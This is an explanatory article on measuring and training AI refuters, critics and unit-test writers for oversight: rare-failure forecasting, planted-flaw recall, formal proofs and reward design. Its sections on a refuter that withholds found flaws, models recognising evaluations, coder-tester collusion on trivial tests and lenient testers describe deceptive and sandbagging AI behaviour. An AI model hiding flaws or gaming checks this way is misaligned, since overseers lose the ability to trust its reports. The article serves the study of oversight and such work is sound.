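Counting failures ignores near misses. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries usually counts as a pass, just like one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences in failure probability to forecast failures in a larger set of prompts. They estimate each test prompt's failure probability, take the ten highest, and extrapolate from how quickly the probability rises as prompts get rarer.

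Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with every further tenfold step:

| How rare the prompt is | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.2% (forecast) |
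| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

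The forecasts in these experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the larger set always came from the same source as the smaller one. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts before a release that will receive a billion has to extrapolate a millionfold, to users who may change their prompts in response to the model. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that can be computed without sampling, but this leaves out every other wording of the same information.

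Angell and colleagues' method doesn't need a fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

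The researchers also measured how often testing only one answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The study used small models that don't reason before answering, and relied on an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful. The estimation method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack.

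*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of runaway behaviours, such as extremely long replies, using only the model's answers. The method raises the threshold in stages. For example, it might keep the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies, generate variations on those, and keep the top tenth again. If a fifth of the prompts reach the target length after three such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The prompts come from random points in another model's representation of words, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

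### Planting flaws to measure recall

The rule of three doesn't apply to a refuter that reads a program and decides where it is likely to break, because its tests aren't random draws. The relevant measure is the refuter's recall. To measure it, an overseer plants a known flaw in each of a set of programs believed to be correct, then gives the refuter the same tools and budget it will have on the real task. If the refuter finds valid counterexamples for 18 of 60 flawed programs, its recall is 30%.

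Let f be the probability, before the search, that the real program has a flaw, and let r be the refuter's recall. With a sound checker, a correct program always produces an empty search, while a flawed one does so with probability 1 − r. After an empty search, the probability of a flaw is therefore

f(1 − r) / (f(1 − r) + 1 − f).

If the search has a recall of 30%, finding nothing lowers the doubt from f = 20% to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%, a reduction of only a quarter.

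| Recall | Chance of a flaw after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 9% (o3-mini on REFUTE) | 18.5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 77% (GPT-5.5 on UOJ-Bench, hard) | 5% |
| 92% (GPT-5.5 on USACO-Judge, hard) | 2% |

Sixty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the search's recall. If it finds 18 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%, which would put the chance of a remaining flaw between 13% and 17%.

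Running the same refuter twice helps less than the formula implies. If two searches with 30% recall were independent, the second empty one would reduce the chance of a flaw from 15% to 11%. But a refuter tends to miss the same flaws again. Gemini 3 Pro had a 44% success rate with one attempt on UOJ-Bench. If its attempts were independent, 100 of them would have broken practically every program, yet seven out of 100 programs survived. The overseer should therefore measure the recall of the whole procedure, including any repeated runs.

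### Planted flaws can be too easy

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of total computing time on programs that contained both planted and real bugs. In tcpdump, a tool that analyses network traffic, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of the 28 known real ones. Across all the programs, they found none of 50 known real bugs.

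Most of the planted bugs came from a tool that looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It adds code that corrupts memory when those parts have a certain value. The planted bugs therefore lay near the code that runs on ordinary inputs, and a fuzzer could often trigger one by copying the right value out of the program. Real bugs tended to lie further from that code. A fuzzer's recall on the planted bugs would have predicted its recall on the real ones very poorly.

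The difference can be much smaller for AI reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench*, twelve models reviewed matched hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that a model had introduced while writing the design, and 9 of 504 that the researchers had planted by changing a single operation. Both rates are low, but the models missed the first kind about three times as often. They also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, so they may have caught some bugs only because they tend to reject designs.

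Software testers have long planted flaws in programs to check their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as < in place of ≤, and runs the program's tests on every copy. The share of mutants that make at least one test fail measures how good the tests are. Coverage can't replace this measure. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that about half of the new tests that caught faults missed by every existing test reached no new lines of code.

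Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, in a loop that counts up by one from 0 until it reaches n, changing the condition "i < n" to "i ≠ n" makes no difference if n is a non-negative integer. Such a mutant has no counterexample, so failing to find one shouldn't count against a refuter. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are like this. If that were true of the 60 programs above, the refuter's real recall would be between 32% and 38%. The overseer can avoid the problem by using only flaws with a known failing input.

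Researchers also check whether mutants resemble real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a mutant is coupled to a real bug if the tests that catch the mutant also tend to catch the bug. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how many mutants are coupled to real bugs, and whether tests that expose real bugs also catch the mutants. Language models seem to produce more realistic mutants than fixed rules do. But Charoosaei and colleagues warn that standard mutations may include too many simple errors in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms.

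Flaws can also arise without anyone planting them. For *BugPilot* (2025), coding agents added features to existing software, and the researchers kept the changes that accidentally broke that software's tests. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains models to reverse real bug fixes. Both methods produced bugs that were harder for coding agents to deal with than earlier artificial ones, although a bug that is hard to repair may still be easy to find. An overseer with access to a project's history can test the refuter on old versions that contain real bugs, if the refuter is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. If recall differs between kinds of flaw, it is safer to put the lowest recall into the formula.

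### A refuter that might hold back

A model may find a flaw and not report it, perhaps to get the program accepted. Its empty searches look the same as those of a model that searched hard and found nothing. Cases with known flaws reveal the difference, because the overseer knows there was a flaw to report. Suppose a model can find 90% of flaws but withholds half of those it finds. Its effective recall is 45%, so an empty search lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to only about 12%. An overseer who assumed 90% recall would have put that chance at about 2%.

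This works only if the refuter can't tell the known cases from the real ones, since otherwise it could report every planted flaw and still hide the others. Williams and colleagues found that a model asked to identify tests recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Planted flaws should therefore be placed in normal work, in code that resembles the rest. They should also include the kinds of flaw that the refuter might have a reason to hide, because a model could report arithmetic errors honestly but fail to mention a security hole.

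### When only a proof will do

Some claims cover so few cases that all of them can be tested. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can try in moments. A function of one 64-bit number would take about 585 years to test at a billion inputs per second. If even a very rare failure is unacceptable in a function that large, the overseer needs a proof. The overseer also needs a proof if attackers choose the inputs, because an attacker who finds one input that fails can send it repeatedly, even if failures are rare on random inputs.

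Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often models can produce such proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote small functions in Lean for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. When a function passed its tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 attempts to prove it wrong.

| Benchmark and model | Passed tests and proved correct | Passed tests, neither proved nor disproved | Passed tests but disproved | Failed tests or other checks |
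|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Opus 4.6 | 29 | 113 | 0 | 47 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 35 | 101 | 0 | 53 |
| VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | 1 | 59 | 0 | 93 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 1 | 43 | 0 | 109 |

On Verina, Opus proved only a fifth of the functions that had passed their tests. The researchers accept that most of the unproved functions are probably correct. The models disproved none of them, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models can disprove a function known to be wrong. Stronger provers have appeared since, so the unproved share is probably smaller now.

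The researchers also examined six bugs from widely used Python libraries, including the derangement bug. All six had passed the libraries' tests. For each one, they wrote a short property in Lean that the corrected code satisfies and the faulty code violates. This shows that a formal property can capture such bugs, but the researchers already knew what the bugs were, so it doesn't show that anyone would have written the right property in advance. They also selected these six from about twenty attempts.

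A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, the researchers' property for derangements restricts only which lists a function accepts, so a function that rejects every list satisfies it. Nobody can yet write a formal property for a claim such as "this chatbot never manipulates its users", so an overseer has to rely on sampling bounds and a refuter whose recall is known.

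## Training models to find counterexamples

If a refuter's recall is too low, an overseer can try to train a better one. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. This suits counterexamples because a checker can decide the reward without a person. But the model needs false claims to practise on, and collections of theorems contain true ones, while even in CounterMath most of the statements are true.

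The model also learns nothing from a failed search. If it can refute a hard claim once in 1,000 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of earning any reward in nine attempts. It then learns mostly from claims it can already refute.

### Making false claims out of theorems

*Learning to Disprove* tackles both problems by removing conditions from proved theorems. Suppose we have proved that C(x) is true whenever H₁(x) and H₂(x) are both true. Dropping H₁ leaves the claim that C(x) is true whenever H₂(x) is. If the theorem needed H₁, this claim is false, and a counterexample is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false. Any such x must also make H₁(x) false, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. A model can therefore earn partial reward for finding an x that makes H₁(x) false, even if it never completes the counterexample.

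The paper's worked example is a step from a model's proof of an AIME problem. It concerns a sequence of integers x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, with these conditions:

- each term from x(5) on equals the term one place back, minus the term two places back, plus the term three places back, minus the term four places back
- x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375
- x(13) is not 420

The conclusion is that x(14) is not 523. This follows because x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103, which is 523 only if x(13) is 420. Training uses the theorem as follows:

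1. A program drops the condition that x(13) is not 420. The new claim is that x(14) is never 523 in a sequence that meets the other conditions.
2. The main goal is a sequence that meets those conditions and has x(14) = 523. The partial goal is a sequence with x(13) = 420.
3. One model proposes a sequence. A correct answer sets x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523, and the rule then gives 267, −211, −375, −420 and −523 for the next five terms. After that the ten values repeat, and running the pattern backwards fills in the terms before x(10).
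4. A second model writes a Lean proof for each goal. The reward is 0.8 if Lean accepts the main proof, plus 0.2 if it accepts the partial one.
5. Both models train on their successful attempts, weighted by reward, and the process starts again.

A sequence in which every term is 420 would earn the 0.2, although it breaks the rule in the first condition. The partial goal is often this easy to meet, so it has a low weight.

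The researchers applied this to 321,929 theorems and got 575,039 candidate problems, taking less than a second per theorem. More than three quarters came from steps in model-written proofs of competition problems, like the example above.

### What the training improved

The trained pair of models solved about 49% of held-out problems of the same kind on the first try, compared with 43% when trained without the partial reward. The pair also solved 222 of the 1,058 formalised CounterMath problems on the first try, while the best existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127.

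Some of that second gain came from pairing two models. Before any training, the same pair already solved about 149 of the 1,058. The researchers also tested the pair with only one of its models trained:

| Which models had the training | Held-out problems | Formalised CounterMath |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| the one that proposes cases | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| the one that writes proofs | 47.2% | 19.1% |
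| both | 49.8% | 20.9% |

Most of the improvement came from writing better proofs, so the result is much stronger evidence that training helps a model prove that a counterexample works than that it helps a model think of one.

The proof-writing model can ignore the sequence that the first model proposes and use its own, because Lean only checks a proof that some suitable sequence exists. The small model in these experiments often ignored the proposed case. The resulting disproof is still valid, but training then rewards the first model for a suggestion that may have been wrong. One remedy would be to have the first model write its case in Lean and insert it into the statement that the second model must prove.

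A claim can also stay true after losing a condition. Lean first removes conditions that the original proof never uses, but a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need. For example, someone could prove that x² ≥ 0 for every positive x by pointing out that a product of two positive numbers is positive. The claim is still true without the word "positive", so it has no counterexample. An unknown share of the candidate problems are like this, so a success rate of 49% understates the models' recall on false claims.

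An earlier draft of the paper misstated the main goal of its example as x(14) ≠ 523 and counted a sequence with x(14) = 0 as correct, although that sequence is not a counterexample. The model runs recorded for the example used the wrong goal, so some training and held-out problems may have had the same error. The result on CounterMath is safer to rely on because its problems did not come from dropping conditions.

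### One model writes programs and another breaks them

Wrong programs are easier to obtain than false theorems. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), a model writes two corrupted versions of a correct program, then gets five attempts per version to find a test that it fails. Later systems train the tester against a coder that is also improving.

In these systems, a test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. If the expected output is wrong, correct programs fail the test, so it is not a counterexample. The reward must therefore favour tests that are both valid and hard to pass.

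Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CURE, a system in which one model writes both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and CURE runs every program on every test. Trusted tests that come with the problem show which programs are right. If every right program passes a new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. Otherwise, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

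Suppose ten programs are correct and six are incorrect. A test that passes all ten correct programs and fails four of the incorrect ones earns 4 points. A test that passes all 16 programs earns nothing, and a test that fails one correct program and passes two incorrect ones loses 2 points.

A simpler reward, given whenever all the correct programs pass, would encourage trivial tests. With that reward, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward.

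CURE raised the share of tests with the right expected output by 38 percentage points on average. Easier tests could also have raised that share, but the tests became more useful for picking out correct programs as well. The accuracy of single programs rose by 5.3 points, while the accuracy of the program that passed the most tests, chosen from 16 programs, rose by 9.0 points.

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two separate models in alternation. Their system, UTRL, needs one correct program for each problem, and a test is valid if that program passes it. The reward for a set of tests is

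λ × (share of the coder's programs that fail a valid test) + (1 − λ) × (valid tests) / max(tests written, τ).

The weight λ balances difficulty against validity, and τ is a minimum number of tests. Without τ, a tester could get the full validity score by writing one trivial test. If τ were 10, that test would earn only a tenth of the full score.

The researchers used the tests to choose the best of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. Choosing with tests from a 4B model trained with UTRL gave a correct program for 14.9% of problems, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4.1's tests, 20.3% for the trusted tests, and about 8% with no selection. With the same base model and training problems, UTRL scored 14.1% and CURE scored 9.7%.

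In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the tester can read the program it is trying to break. One program, which had to list all triples in a list that add up to zero, passed all the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers. During training, the tester learned to try lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug. When the researchers hid the programs from the tester, the coder's score on a set of short programming tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.7%.

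Code-A1 weights validity and difficulty equally in the tester's reward. A combined score for validity and bug-finding fell from 7.1 to 3.9 without the validity reward. The tester converged on trivial tests without the difficulty reward.

### Collusion, stalling and false agreement

If one model writes both the programs and the tests, and can see the program it is testing, it may write trivial tests because the reward it gains as a coder makes up for what it loses as a tester. Code-A1 prevents this by using separate models with opposing rewards. Its coder beat a single-model version by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, but that version couldn't see the programs it tested, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm from collusion. CURE instead removes the incentive by rewarding its coder only on the trusted tests.

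UTRL's two models made no notable gains in their third round of training. After the first round, the tester found bugs in 62.6% of the coder's programs. That share fell to 37.5% after the coder trained against those tests, then rose to 44.7% after the tester trained again. Some decline is expected as the coder improves, because a program with no bugs can't fail a valid test. But only about 15% of the trained coder's programs were fully correct, so the tester still had plenty of bugs to find. Lee and colleagues think a larger tester would keep improving for longer. Another option is to use bugs from outside the pair, as in *ATGen* (2025), where GPT-4o-mini writes the faulty programs.

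A coder can also forget what it learned earlier while it adapts to new tests. Code-A1 stores the tests that the coder has failed and keeps using them until the coder passes them. Without this store, the coder's score on the short tasks was three points lower, at 69.7%.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that UTRL still depends on correct programs and CURE on trusted tests. Some systems try to avoid needing either by judging programs and tests by how well they agree. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a tester trained this way may become more lenient towards its coder and hide the coder's weaknesses. When every program fails a test, the test may be wrong, but *CoSPlay* (2026) recommends against simply deleting it because it may have exposed a bug that all the programs share.

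In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which a model writes programs and then predicts their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy in these runs rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when a prediction was rewarded only for agreeing with the model's other predictions. Without the filter, accuracy ended below 1% in every run.

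Rewarding agreement without the filter led the model to settle on consistent but wrong answers. Rewarding the true output didn't prevent this collapse, because the training set filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous. Even when the filter let through only 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the model's reward for agreement and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. A refuter's training set may also need a filter to remove claims that no checker can decide.

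### Critics trained on planted bugs

When a checker can't run the answer, the trainer needs another way to know where the flaws are. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that would rank highly.

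CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more about which critique was best when they had no known bug to look for.

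The longer a critique's list of problems, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also an invented one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + k × (number of passages criticised).

With a larger k, CriticGPT finds more real bugs but also reports more nonexistent ones. The researchers didn't know which k would be best for training other models, because testing each value would have required repeating the whole training process. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

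### Verifiers whose objections are checked

A critic can reach the right verdict for a false reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1 for sound, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so it earned full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof 0 even if it had made up the flaw it listed.

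The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward, provided that it used the required format, became

(1 − |its score − the expert's score|) × (the meta-verifier's rating).

The reward multiplies the two parts, so a made-up flaw can cancel the reward for a correct score. The average rating of the verifier's objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, so part of the rise may reflect what that model tends to accept.

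Checking an objection is easier than finding one, so the researchers also used the two models to label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the proof got a low score only if enough of the objections passed the check. If none did, the proof counted as correct, although it could still have an undiscovered flaw. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

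The researchers also trained the proof-writing model to criticise its own proofs, basing 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. If it writes a worthless proof, it gets no reward for calling the proof correct, but 0.24 for correctly identifying the flaw.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to set the reward, and its final system accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. The system outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. Requiring eight passes catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more sound ones. For example, if each check caught a flawed proof 40% of the time and rejected a sound one 5% of the time, eight independent checks would catch 98% of the flawed proofs but reject 34% of the sound ones.

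Confirming each flaw before rejecting a proof can limit those false alarms. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent with such a step rejected all 10 invalid proofs in a small test and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. One of its three mistakes was rejecting a proof that inverted certain entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but the human expert had assumed they were positive. The agent's objection was correct for the claim as written, so the right fix was to add the missing condition.

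### A reward rule for refuters

An overseer could combine these findings by giving a refuter a mixture of true and false claims and letting it either submit one case or report that it found none:

| Refuter's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| a case that the checker accepts | 1 |
| "none found" | 0 |
| a case that the checker rejects | −c |

If the refuter thinks its case has a probability q of being valid, submitting it earns q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

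q > c/(1 + c).

Raising the penalty c makes the refuter invent fewer flaws but miss more real ones. A sensible value for c is the harm of a false report divided by the benefit of a true one. If a false report wastes one hour of a maintainer's time and a real bug is worth four hours, c is 1/4, and the refuter should submit any case with more than a 20% chance of being valid. When a program checks the reports, c can be close to zero.

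None of the studies discussed here tested this penalty directly. CriticGPT's results show that a critic that misses fewer flaws tends to invent more, but they don't show that a penalty would control this tradeoff. Early in training, when nearly every case is invalid, a large c could teach the refuter never to submit anything, so it would be safer to start c near zero and raise it gradually. Answering "none found" earns nothing even when the claim is true, because otherwise the refuter could collect rewards without searching.

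The rule rewards the model for a case, not for a verdict alone. DeepSeekMath-V2's first reward and the critics in debate training that won votes with spurious objections both show why. *ProofVerifier* (2026) adds that a verifier rewarded only for verdicts can start to repeat itself or give abrupt, unsupported verdicts, while still sometimes being right. An overseer who also wants a verdict could train it with a separate reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) reports that, for a model that checks images, separate rewards worked better than a joint one.

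When a claim is made by dropping a condition, the refuter could earn a reward of up to 0.2 for a case that breaks that condition. The evidence for this reward is the rise from 43% to 49% in *Learning to Disprove*. The checker should confirm that the proof uses the refuter's own case.

The choice of claims matters as much as the reward. Pu and colleagues' results support training only on claims that a checker can settle. Experiments with CURE and Code-A1 show that testers drift towards trivial tests when they get no reward for difficulty, so the overseer should also leave out most claims that a quick random search can refute. If the refuter trains against another model, Code-A1's results support keeping old failures in the training data. The argument for using two separate models is plausible but has less evidence.

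*Checking the Checkers* (2026) warns that a checker's errors become part of the trained model's behaviour. A person should therefore read a sample of the rewarded cases, especially if the checker is itself a model. The overseer should also keep some known flaws out of training, including some that occurred naturally, and count missed flaws and invented flaws separately. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports both, giving how often a verifier finds every known error in a proof and how many false errors it adds.
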